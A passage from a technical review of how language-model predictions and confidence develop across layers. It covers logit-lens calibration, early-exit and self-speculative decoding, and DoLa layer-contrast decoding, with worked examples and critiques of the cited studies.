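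However, truncating the unembedding leaves the entropy-neuron mechanism intact, because that mechanism works through the normalization that precedes the unembedding. In the three-entry example, the unembedding already has zeros for the third entry, so truncation would change nothing. Blocking the neuron's effect would require removing the null-space component from the hidden state before normalization, or freezing the divisor. Truncation should therefore change ECE only slightly, even if entropy neurons were responsible for most of the calibration.

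The layer curves are better evidence that the final layer isn't solely responsible for the improvement in calibration. Phi-2's ECE was already falling at layers 29 and 30, before the neurons of the last MLP could act. Those neurons can explain at most part of the improvement at layer 31. Earlier components could contribute by writing to the null space or by directly lowering the leading letter's logit relative to the others.

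Intervention experiments on entropy neurons show how particular neurons change confidence, but not how much of a model's calibration on exam questions those neurons account for. Joshi and colleagues' curves show calibration improving across several layers, but they don't identify the components responsible. Both accounts could be true of Phi-2, which also has entropy neurons.

Joshi and colleagues found that the calibration direction is spread over the unembedding's singular directions instead of being concentrated in the null space. They take this as a sign of a separate mechanism. But the direction is an average of whole-layer updates, which should contain some of everything those layers do, so it should be spread out whether or not there is a separate mechanism.

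### Languages other than English

In other languages, the last layer can have worse calibration than the layers shortly before it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on MMLU questions in 15 languages. They took the model's final answer and read its probability at each earlier layer:

confidence at layer l = probability that layer l gives to the final answer

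They compared this confidence with the accuracy of the model's final answers, which is the same for every layer, so the comparison tests which layer's confidence best indicates how far to trust the output. Joshi and colleagues instead compared each layer's confidence with the accuracy of that layer's own answers.

At the last layer, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other 14 languages. For English, the ECE fell steadily with depth, without the temporary rise that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama 3. For many other languages, it was lowest at layer 24 or later, then rose toward the output. Most non-English languages showed the same pattern in the other model families and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

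Zhou and colleagues chose layers using labeled questions, then tested those layers on new questions. The table compares results, in percent, for Llama and Aya, a multilingual model. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so random confidence scores would give 50.

| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
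| Last layer | 22.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 68.3 |
| Last layer with a fitted temperature | 23.4 | 64.1 | 15.4 | 68.3 |
| Best single layer | 14.3 | 71.4 | 17.6 | 66.7 |
| Average of layers chosen for each language | 6.0 | 72.9 | 11.4 | 68.4 |

Scaling with a single temperature improved calibration in Aya, which was overconfident in every language. It didn't help Llama, because Llama's errors varied between languages and no single temperature could correct them all. Temperature scaling also didn't change the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Using earlier layers instead of the output raised Llama's AUROC by 7 to 9 points, but Aya's hardly at all.

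Zhou and colleagues suggest that middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that the last layer then specializes in English output. They did not test this by intervention, and their own numbers suggest another contribution. Llama's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. If the four letters had shared all the probability, the top one could never have had less than 25%, so some probability must have gone to other tokens. Part of the apparent underconfidence may thus be uncertainty about the format of the answer. (The Chinese figures are a poor guide in any case, because accuracy there was below chance.)

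It is also unclear whether the experiments normalized the intermediate hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The published formula omits this step. If the experiments did too, confidence would depend partly on the magnitude of the hidden state, which grows with depth.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama on problems where it had to write out an answer. One of their measures of confidence was the average gap in probability between the top two tokens. On grade-school mathematics in seven languages other than English, some earlier layer always had a lower ECE than the last one. The difference was largest in Bengali, where the ECE was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. But the model solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, so a layer could have a low ECE by assigning low confidence to every answer, even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

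Picking the best layer after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is. In a fairer test, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose a layer for each problem and evaluated it on new problems. For mathematics, the average ECE fell from 38.4% to 19.2% in the non-English languages but rose from 14.8% to 20.1% in English. For open-ended factual questions, it fell only from 25.7% to 23.7% in the non-English languages.

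These results show that the advantage of earlier layers extends beyond multiple choice, at least in some languages. They don't show that the confidence correction phase does too, because the evidence for that phase comes from single-letter answers.

### Where post-trained models diverge from base models

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration applies to training with cross-entropy and gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. Luo and colleagues used the base model as a reference for calibrating its post-trained version. When the two models gave different answers, their layer-by-layer predictions diverged sharply after a certain layer, which they call the prediction divergence layer.

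DiCal, their method, treats questions on which the models agree separately from those on which they disagree. For a disagreement, it estimates the chance that the post-trained model is right as a product:

chance of being right = chance that either model is right × chance that it is the post-trained one

When the base and post-trained models disagree, DiCal calculates a target confidence by multiplying two factors. The first is the total probability that the base model gives to the two models' answers. The second is the share of support that the layers after the divergence point give to the post-trained model's answer. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to its own answer, B, and 0.3 to the post-trained model's answer, C, so the first factor is 0.8. If the later layers give C three quarters of the support, the target confidence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. DiCal fits a temperature for disagreements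 to these targets, so it doesn't need to know the correct answers. On MMLU, it reduced the expected calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B from 13.8% to 0.7% without changing any answers.

Mixing the two kinds of question can hide calibration errors. Suppose 100 answers each have a confidence of 0.8. The models agree on 75, of which 90% are correct, and disagree on 25, of which only half are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the ECE is zero even though the model is underconfident by 10 points on the agreements and overconfident by 30 points on the disagreements. Luo and colleagues propose a version of the ECE that exposes this cancellation.

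An earlier version of the method chose, for each question, the layer where the divergence between the two models' readings increased most. To test whether the exact layer matters, the researchers compared this with always starting at the same layer. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 2.4% when the layer was chosen for each question, 4.7% when they started a quarter of the way up the stack, 4.9% when they started halfway, and 2.8% when they started three quarters of the way up. The difference between 2.4% and 2.8% is within the variation between runs. The useful information therefore seems to lie in the later layers, but the experiment gives little evidence for locating it separately for each question. It also doesn't show that post-training caused the miscalibration by changing those layers.

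*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked factual errors in which the wrong answer's final probability was at least 0.95. The top two logits stayed within about 0.3 of each other through layer 26, then moved more than 4 apart within three layers. The selection makes this late rise in confidence likely, because it excludes every case in which the last layers lowered confidence below 0.95, so the rise may not be evidence against a late correction. Base and post-trained models showed the same surge, but there were only 97 such errors in base models, compared with 1,366 in post-trained Mistral 7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B.

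### Confidence on rewritten news articles

Confidence could fall in late layers because of signs that a particular answer is wrong, or it could fall by about the same amount for all answers. These possibilities are hard to tell apart unless accuracy changes, as it does in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026). Singh, Goyal and Sharma asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether news articles were real or fake, with the two answers randomly assigned to A and B.

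On the original articles, the logit lens showed a confidence correction phase in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The extent of the correction varied by dataset. Llama ended with an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of 0.016 on LUN, but an accuracy of 0.596 and an ECE of 0.173 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news.

The researchers then tested the models on articles that another language model had rewritten, with fake news in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real news in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and the ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging set of rewrites, every model did worse than chance on every dataset.

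Tone accounted for much of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE). Rewriting articles in an objective or neutral tone changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. GPT-3.5 produced all of these rewrites, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. Singh and colleagues also note that they still need a control task, such as identifying the topic of the same articles, to check whether the rewrites make the models worse at everything.

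Singh and colleagues describe the attacks as breaking the models' self-correction, but the figures for Llama on LUN suggest that the last layers may have continued to lower confidence as usual. Because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, average confidence must have been at least 0.85 on the original articles and at most 0.82 on the rewritten ones, where accuracy averaged 0.49. They put confidence in the upper layers at about 0.95 under attack, so the last layers seem to have reduced it there too. But final confidence differed only slightly between the two conditions, while accuracy differed by 38 points. We would expect this if the late layers lower confidence by an amount that suits ordinary articles, largely regardless of whether the answer is right.

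## Using intermediate confidence to stop computation early

If the last few layers only confirm a token that already ranks first, a program could skip them and save time. Engineers call this early exit. After each layer l, the program computes a score from the hidden state or the intermediate prediction and compares it with a threshold λ:

if score(l) ≥ λ, output the top token at layer l; otherwise run layer l+1

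The invented trajectory for "The capital of France is" shows how much early stopping depends on the confidence score. This table adds a runner-up token for the last six of the eight layers.

| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Runner-up | Its probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Paris | 0.15 | London | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | London | 0.34 | Paris | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.41 | London | 0.31 | 0.10 |
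| 6 | Paris | 0.58 | London | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.83 | London | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.91 | London | 0.03 | 0.88 |

With a threshold λ of 0.3, the program stops at layer 4 and outputs "London" if the score is the top token's probability, as in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025). If the score is the gap between the top two probabilities, it stops at layer 6 and outputs "Paris". With the gap score and a λ of 0.8, it runs all eight layers, although "Paris" has been the top token since layer 5. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) uses the term "premature exiting" for stopping on a wrong prediction and "delayed exiting" for continuing past a correct one.

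### Three scores and a falling threshold

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, tested early exit on T5, a model in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder, here with eight layers, writes the output. Only the decoder could stop early. They trained all its layers to predict the next token, with more weight on the higher ones, and compared three scores:

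- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the one from the layer before
- the output of a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one

Using the gap let the model skip the most layers for a given quality, but computing it requires a full unembedding after every layer. In one setting, news summaries took an average of 2.62 layers per token and generation was an estimated 2.57 times as fast, even though the decoder did about twice as much arithmetic. Generation was still faster because the next layer can start while the unembedding runs. The classifier takes much less computation than the gap. The similarity score often did worse than stopping every token at the same fixed layer.

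Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage, because more tokens follow them. When the researchers replaced a single token in a summary, the score fell further the earlier the replacement came. They therefore made the threshold fall during generation:

λ(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1 e^(−τt/N)

t is the number of tokens written so far, N is the maximum length, and τ controls how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold is 0.82 for the first token, 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end.

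To estimate how much computation early exit could save, they also built an oracle, a rule that is given the final token in advance and stops at the first layer that ranks it first. It used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. No real score can match this oracle, because the final token isn't available in advance. In the "Paris" example, the oracle would stop at layer 3, where "Paris" first takes the lead, although "London" briefly overtakes it afterward and the prediction depth is therefore 5.

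### What the guarantee covers

Schuster and colleagues also gave a method for choosing λ so that quality falls by no more than a tolerance δ. The user picks one of two conditions:

average distance between early output and full output ≤ δ

average (error of early output − error of full output) ≤ δ

The distances and errors run from 0 to 1. The first condition, textual consistency, needs only a set of sample prompts. The second, risk consistency, also needs reference outputs, such as human translations, to measure error against.

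The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and works down. For each one, it measures the average distance Ê (or the average added error) on n sample prompts and tests whether a result this low could easily be luck. In its simplest form, when Ê is below δ, the test computes

p = e^(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

and accepts the threshold if p is at most 0.05. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured distance of 0.04 passes (p = 0.03) and 0.05 fails (p = 0.08). With 100 prompts even a measured distance of zero would fail, since p would be 0.14, and the model would have to run all its layers.

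Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula and, according to *Fast yet Safe* (2024), about 8,000 sample prompts. That paper repeated the experiments with 100 and 1,000 prompts and found that a different statistical bound saved more computation for the same guarantee.

The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability over the choice of sample prompts, the average for new prompts of the same kind stays within δ. Individual outputs can still differ completely from the full model's. If the threshold was chosen on news articles, the guarantee does not extend to legal contracts.

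Neither textual consistency nor risk consistency measures whether an output is true. Textual consistency measures agreement with the full model, so it penalizes an early output that corrects the full model's error but not one that repeats it. Risk consistency depends on the reference and the error measure. If the measure is word overlap, a summary that says a team "lost" when it "won" scores almost as well as a correct one.

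In 2022, Schuster and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the two highest token probabilities. With a risk tolerance of 0.05, they estimated speedups of 3.5 times for summaries, 2.7 for translation and 1.6 for short answers. With a tolerance of 0.02, the speedup for summaries fell to 2.0. These estimates come from a small model whose layers had all learned to predict tokens, so they may not hold for other models.

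### Missing keys and values

When a layer attends to earlier positions, it uses a key and a value for each of them. The key determines how much attention a position gets, and the value is what the position contributes. Both come from the hidden state that entered that layer, and programs store them to avoid recomputing them for every new token. If the model stops at layer 6 of 8, layers 7 and 8 produce no key or value for that position, so these are missing when a later token needs all eight layers.

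Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's hidden state to the skipped layers above it, and each skipped layer computed its own key and value from that state. The oracle's score of 38.24 includes this approximation, so the copying did little harm. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values directly, the score dropped to 23.02. Each layer has its own matrices for computing keys and values, so those from one layer don't work well in another.

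*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared copying with three other remedies on Llama 3.2 1B. The first saves the exit state and runs the skipped layers later, which is exact but loses much of the time saved. The second requires each token to exit no later than the one before, so that no token reaches a layer with gaps. The third hides the incomplete positions from the deeper layers, which hurt accuracy so much that the model had to run more layers to compensate. At equal accuracy, the second was faster than copying, but it limits which tokens can use the full model. *FlexEE* (2026), designed for systems that must load each layer's weights from slower memory, saves the exit state and resumes computation only when a later token needs it.

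In Shen and Zou's own method, a token that "exits" still passes through the remaining layers, but in copies compressed to 4-bit weights, which fill in the missing keys and values. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 3 of its 32 layers at full precision and ran 1.78 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. Compressing every layer made it 1.88 times as fast, with 69.8% accuracy. Most of the speedup therefore comes from compression, and the result doesn't show that the answer was settled by layer 3.

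### Training early layers to predict

Most language models learn to predict only from the last layer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) also trained models to predict from intermediate layers. They added a loss for these predictions, all read through the model's one unembedding. They also skipped layers at random during training, never the first and most often the last, at a rate of up to 10% or 20%.

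In Llama 2 7B, this reduced the perplexity of the middle layer's predictions on Wikipedia text from 1,900 to 8.1, compared with 4.3 at the last layer. But on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, the middle layer's accuracy rose only from 0.6% to 11.8%, while the original model's last layer reached 58.5%. On multiple-choice MMLU, the middle layer reached 40.2%, compared with 46.0% for the original model's last layer. As with pruning, stopping at the middle layer harmed multiple-choice answers less than written ones.

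The training can also weaken the full model. Llama 3 8B's final MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

In the self-speculative decoding method of Elhoushi and colleagues, the early layers only draft tokens, several in a row. The remaining layers then process all of those positions at once and give the full model's choice at each. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement and replaces the token there with the full model's choice.

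If the early layers draft "trumpet and leads a" but the full model would have put "composes" after "and", the program keeps "trumpet and" and replaces "leads" with "composes". It discards "a" because it followed a wrong token. The check is fast because generation usually spends more time loading weights than doing arithmetic, so one pass over four positions takes little longer than a pass over one. This pass also fills in the missing keys and values.

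When the remaining layers check each token predicted by the early layers, a high confidence score on a wrong token wastes time but doesn't change the text. With greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, the output matches what the full model would have written, except when rounding flips a rare near-tie. When a retrained Llama 2 7B wrote news summaries using only its first 8 layers, it scored 0.012 on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs. With the remaining 24 layers checking, it scored 0.078 and generated text 1.86 times as fast as normal. The original model, before retraining, scored 0.079. The check preserves the retrained model's output, so it can't recover any accuracy lost in retraining.

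Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, give a formula for the speedup when loading weights takes all the time. Let α be the chance that the full model agrees with a drafted token, E the number of drafting layers, L the total and w the number of positions checked together. If agreements are independent,

speedup = (1 − α^w) / (1 − α) × L / (wE + L − E)

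The first factor is the average number of tokens produced per round, including the replacement, and the second accounts for the computation each round takes. When 8 of 32 layers draft four tokens at a time, the speedup is 1.97 for α = 0.9 and 1.45 for α = 0.7. For α = 0.2, the speedup is 0.71, which is slower than normal generation.

Amer, Das and Kurdahi (2026) observed such slowdowns in *ConfLayers* when they ran DEL, a method that chooses the drafting depth as it goes, on ordinary Llama 2 and 3 models without LayerSkip training. DEL ran at 0.73 to 0.99 times normal speed. Their own method, which needs no training, ran at 1.05 to 1.38 times normal speed. It drafts with layers from throughout the stack. It applies the unembedding at each layer, converts the entropy of the resulting distribution to a confidence from 0 to 1, and drops layers whose confidence is low compared with their neighbors'.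 Low confidence at a layer is weak evidence that the model can do without that layer, but the full model checks the draft, so a bad choice doesn't harm the text.

*KnapSpec* (2026) describes several other ways to build the draft, including Kangaroo, which trains a small adapter between the early layers and the output, and SWIFT, which searches for layers to skip while the model runs. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) uses looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It produces the draft with fewer repetitions and checks it with the full number.

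### How much recent models gain

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested several generations of models without retraining them. They used an oracle that stops once the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final logits reaches a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 points. The table gives the percentage of layers skipped on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

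| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26 | 4.48 |

Even when it used the final logits, this rule saved almost no computation in most of the newer models. But gpt-oss-20B, from 2025, allowed more skipping than Llama 2. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models generally suit early exit better, and that dense models suit it better than mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of each layer for any token.

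Early exit could save more computation than the oracle suggests, because the oracle requires the whole set of logits to resemble the final set, although the output depends only on the top token, and because it uses the model's ordinary unembedding. Shen and Zou gave Llama 3.2 1B trained exit layers and let an oracle stop at the first one whose top token was right. They calculated a possible speedup of 3.3 times on grade-school mathematics with a 6% drop in accuracy, without accounting for missing keys and values. The choice of read-out therefore affects how much computation early exit seems able to save.

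The same problem complicates the claim that newer training moves decisions later. There is good evidence that training makes middle layers harder to read. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers' logits became less similar to the final ones as pre-training went on. Elhoushi and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text. With more text, perplexity fell at the last layer but rose drastically at the middle one, unless they added the early-exit loss. Post-training seems to have a similar effect, since the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B began to resemble its final output at later layers than the base version did.

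Greater representational drift between the middle layers and the last one would also make these readings worse. In Llama 3 8B, the middle layer's perplexity on a sample of books was about 269,000, while giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of about 128,000. A prediction that had not yet formed should not be worse than a uniform guess, so at least part of the problem must lie in the read-out. One could test whether predictions themselves form at later layers by training a tuned lens on each checkpoint and checking whether its prediction depth increases too.

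Serving many users at once reduces the gains further. A server processes requests in batches and loads each layer's weights once for the whole batch. If 90% of tokens can stop early, the chance that all 64 tokens in a batch can stop early at the same step is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, so the server must load the deep layers at almost every step. Liu and colleagues' system, DREX, makes the tokens that need more layers wait, then processes them together. On news summaries, it ran LayerSkip versions of Llama 2 and 3 at 1.58 to 1.91 times normal speed, with ROUGE-2 scores between 1.4 points lower and 1.0 point higher than those of the same models without early exit.

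Unlike the checking methods, DREX accepts a token once its gap passes the threshold. On a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B, stopping half the tokens after layer 15 of 40 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 26.4% to 21.6%, even when the system processed one request at a time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is today's early-exit models rather than the systems that serve them.

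### When a high score is misleading

A confidence score describes the hidden state at one layer, but the final token also depends on what the later layers add. In one of Elhoushi and colleagues' examples, Llama 1 7B was completing a Python function. The token "range" ranked first as early as layer 7, lost first place somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. Stopping at layer 7 would have produced the right token, even though stopping later, during the lapse, would not. Stopping early can even improve accuracy on misleading prompts, but only when the early answer differs from the full model's.

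Intermediate predictions can also be confidently wrong, as the middle layers' overconfidence on exam questions suggests. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that layer 4 of BERT-large, a 24-layer classifier, gave the wrong one of two classes a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of examples. Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, found the same problem in text generation. In a blog post about Hawaii, early layers gave high probabilities to wrong tokens at positions where the right token, such as "tropical", emerged only in deep layers. Wen and Feng had trained a separate unembedding for each intermediate layer, so a mismatched read-out isn't the only cause.

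Their remedy is to divide the logits at layer l by a temperature that falls with depth:

T(l) = 1 + a(1 − l/L)

With a = 0.2, the temperature at layer 8 of 32 is 1.15. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, this lowers the probability of "trumpet" from 0.84 to 0.80. The higher temperature makes early exits rarer, but it lowers confidence in right and wrong tokens alike, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Wen and Feng still had the full model check every draft. Their system also stops drafting when a token hasn't passed the threshold by layer 10, or after eight tokens. It reached average speedups of 1.93x to 2.33x on four older models from the Vicuna and CodeLlama families.

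The similarity between successive hidden states is an even less direct sign of confidence. Under pre-normalization, it tends to rise with depth simply because the hidden state grows. A small change in direction can also still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

An early-exit rule also stops at the first layer where a token's confidence passes the threshold, so a wrong token can be accepted at any layer. Suppose a wrong token has a 1% chance of passing at each of 30 layers. If these chances were independent, the model would stop on a wrong token about 26% of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighboring layers tend to make the same mistakes, but a threshold with an acceptable error rate at one layer may still let through too many errors across all the layers.

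The most direct evidence that a score is reliable is the share of stopped tokens that match the full model's, measured on the same kind of text. Liu and colleagues set thresholds this way, allowing 1% or 3% of stopped tokens to differ. They warn that these limits do not bound the loss in task performance. The measurement feeds the model a fixed text, so a wrong token doesn't affect later ones as it would during generation. If each solution contains 50 early exits, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 39% of solutions will contain at least one wrong token. Some of these errors will only change the wording, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Across all of Liu and colleagues' settings, early exit itself lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 33 points but caused no loss on news summaries.

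## Contrasting early and late layers to make answers more factual

Layer contrast subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's, which favors tokens whose probability rises between the two. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *DoLa* (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It needs no extra training, second model or outside source of facts.

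### How DoLa chooses a token

For every new token, DoLa goes through these steps:

1. Run the whole model, and read the next-token distribution at several candidate early layers with the logit lens.
2. Pick the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. Exclude every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token by the logarithm of its final probability minus the logarithm of its early probability.

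The measure of difference in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

m = ½ (p + q)

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when no token has a positive probability in both.

Chuang and colleagues use the capital of Washington State as an illustration. The capital is Olympia, but Seattle is much better known. Suppose the chosen early layer and the last layer give these invented probabilities:

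| Token | Final | Early | Final / early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Tacoma | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 |

If we count all other tokens as one, the JSD between the two distributions is about 0.27 bits. Ordinary greedy decoding would output "Seattle". Choosing by ratio alone would output "Tacoma", whose probability grew fortyfold but is still only 2%, so DoLa needs the plausibility cutoff in step 3. The cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, or 4.5%, which excludes "Tacoma". DoLa then chooses "Olympia", whose ratio is 8, over "Seattle", whose ratio is 1.5.

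A softmax over the scores turns these ratios into new probabilities, 0.84 for "Olympia" and 0.16 for "Seattle", which are no longer the model's calibrated probabilities. If the early layer had given "Olympia" 0.01 instead of 0.05, its new probability would be 0.96, although the model's output would be the same. The cutoff also distorts confidence. When the top token has a final probability above about 0.91, all other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability, so none can pass the cutoff and the top token's new probability is exactly 1. DoLa therefore can't change these predictions, whether they are right or wrong.

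### Results on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the four original LLaMA models, released in 2023. They divided the layers into two to four ranges and used validation data to choose one range of candidate layers for each task. The table gives scores in percent, without and with DoLa. In FACTOR, the model has to identify which of four continuations of a passage is true, and StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts.

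| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

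The large gains are all on TruthfulQA, and mostly on its written answers, which count only if they are both truthful and informative. In the 33B model, part of the gain came from answering more often. Without DoLa, the model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions, a reply that counts as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, it gave that reply to 8%, and its rate of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Among informative answers, the truthful share rose from 46% to 53%, a much smaller improvement than the 17-point gain in the table.

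DoLa also tended to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. In their tests, DoLa increased decoding time by 1–8%, but later papers reported larger increases. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, measured 24% for LLaMA 7B. When Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, made every early layer a candidate, the increase was 27% for Llama 2 7B and 65% for the 70B model.

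The method lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

### Whether the difference isolates facts

DoLa is based on the assumptions that earlier layers hold plausible but generic guesses, that later layers add facts, and that subtracting the guesses leaves the facts.

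To support the claim that facts enter late, Chuang and colleagues tracked LLaMA 7B's next-token distributions across layers as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The intermediate distributions came close to the final one by the middle layers for function words and phrases copied from the question, but stayed far from it even in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". A larger test on text with labeled names fits this pattern. The embedding layer was the one that differed most from the last layer for 76% of ordinary tokens, but for only 36% of tokens in names.

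Predictions of names therefore keep changing in late layers. But those layers could be retrieving a fact, raising confidence in a fact already found, or converting it into the format that the unembedding reads. Using a tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that correct one-token answers first ranked top near the middle layers, on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, also notes that the tuned lens often finds factual information much earlier than the logit lens does. DoLa's readings may therefore make facts seem to emerge later than they do.

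The probability of a wrong answer can also rise in the late layers. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions across the layers of several models. Both stayed low until they spiked at the same layer. If "Olympia" and "Seattle" both become ten times as likely, the contrast gives them the same score and can't choose between them.

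The premise that early layers produce generic predictions is even harder to support. The tuned lens does give mostly common words in early layers, but DoLa uses the logit lens, whose early top tokens are mostly rare. Chuang and colleagues also tried contrasting the last layer with the embedding, which contains only the current token. This raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option from 25.6% to 31.6%, nearly matching ordinary DoLa's 32.2%. Subtracting a generic prediction of the answer can't explain that gain. Always contrasting with layer 30, almost at the end of the model, gave 34.5%, though one would expect predictions to stop being generic well before that layer.

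For LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, DoLa's method for choosing a layer was close to a fixed rule. Sakai and colleagues found that it picked layer 16, the earliest layer allowed, more than 80% of the time. The choice of layer still affects results. On FACTOR, choosing layers at random made the three larger LLaMA models worse than ordinary decoding, though it slightly improved the 7B model.

The third premise requires the early probabilities to be reasonably accurate, because the score divides by them. If a better lens gave "Olympia" an early probability of 0.30 instead of 0.05, its ratio would drop from 8 to 1.3, and "Seattle" would score higher. The logit lens can underestimate the probabilities of some tokens by a similar factor on every text. The contrast would then raise those tokens' scores whatever the question was, and any improvement in factual accuracy would be accidental. Repeating the LLaMA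 experiments with a tuned lens would show how much of the gain depends on this bias.

### When the early distribution is nearly flat

DoLa may have little effect in some newer models, because the early distributions it subtracts can be almost uniform. *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, these distributions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final distribution. These figures appear to be in nats, which use natural logarithms. A uniform distribution over Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76 nats.

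Dividing by a flat distribution multiplies every token's probability by the same number, and the softmax cancels that factor. The tokens that pass the cutoff keep their order, so only the cutoff has any effect. In greedy decoding, the cutoff has no effect either, because it never excludes the top token.

This could explain why DoLa made so little difference when Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from seven families. They tried four ranges of layers and six cutoffs for each model and reported the best result. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and that of Pythia 6.9B from 0.23 to 0.26. Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B scored the same with and without DoLa, to two decimal places, on all three of the test's measures. Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. On FACTOR, only the original LLaMA model improved by more than a point.

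Da Silva and colleagues also found a problem in how Chuang and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers. Such a test usually adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, which are never positive, so an extra token cannot raise the total. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax in this one test because the scores were higher without it. DoLa's raw scores can be positive, so a longer answer may score higher just because it has more tokens. For example, dividing by a flat distribution over 128,000 tokens adds about 11.8 to each token's score.

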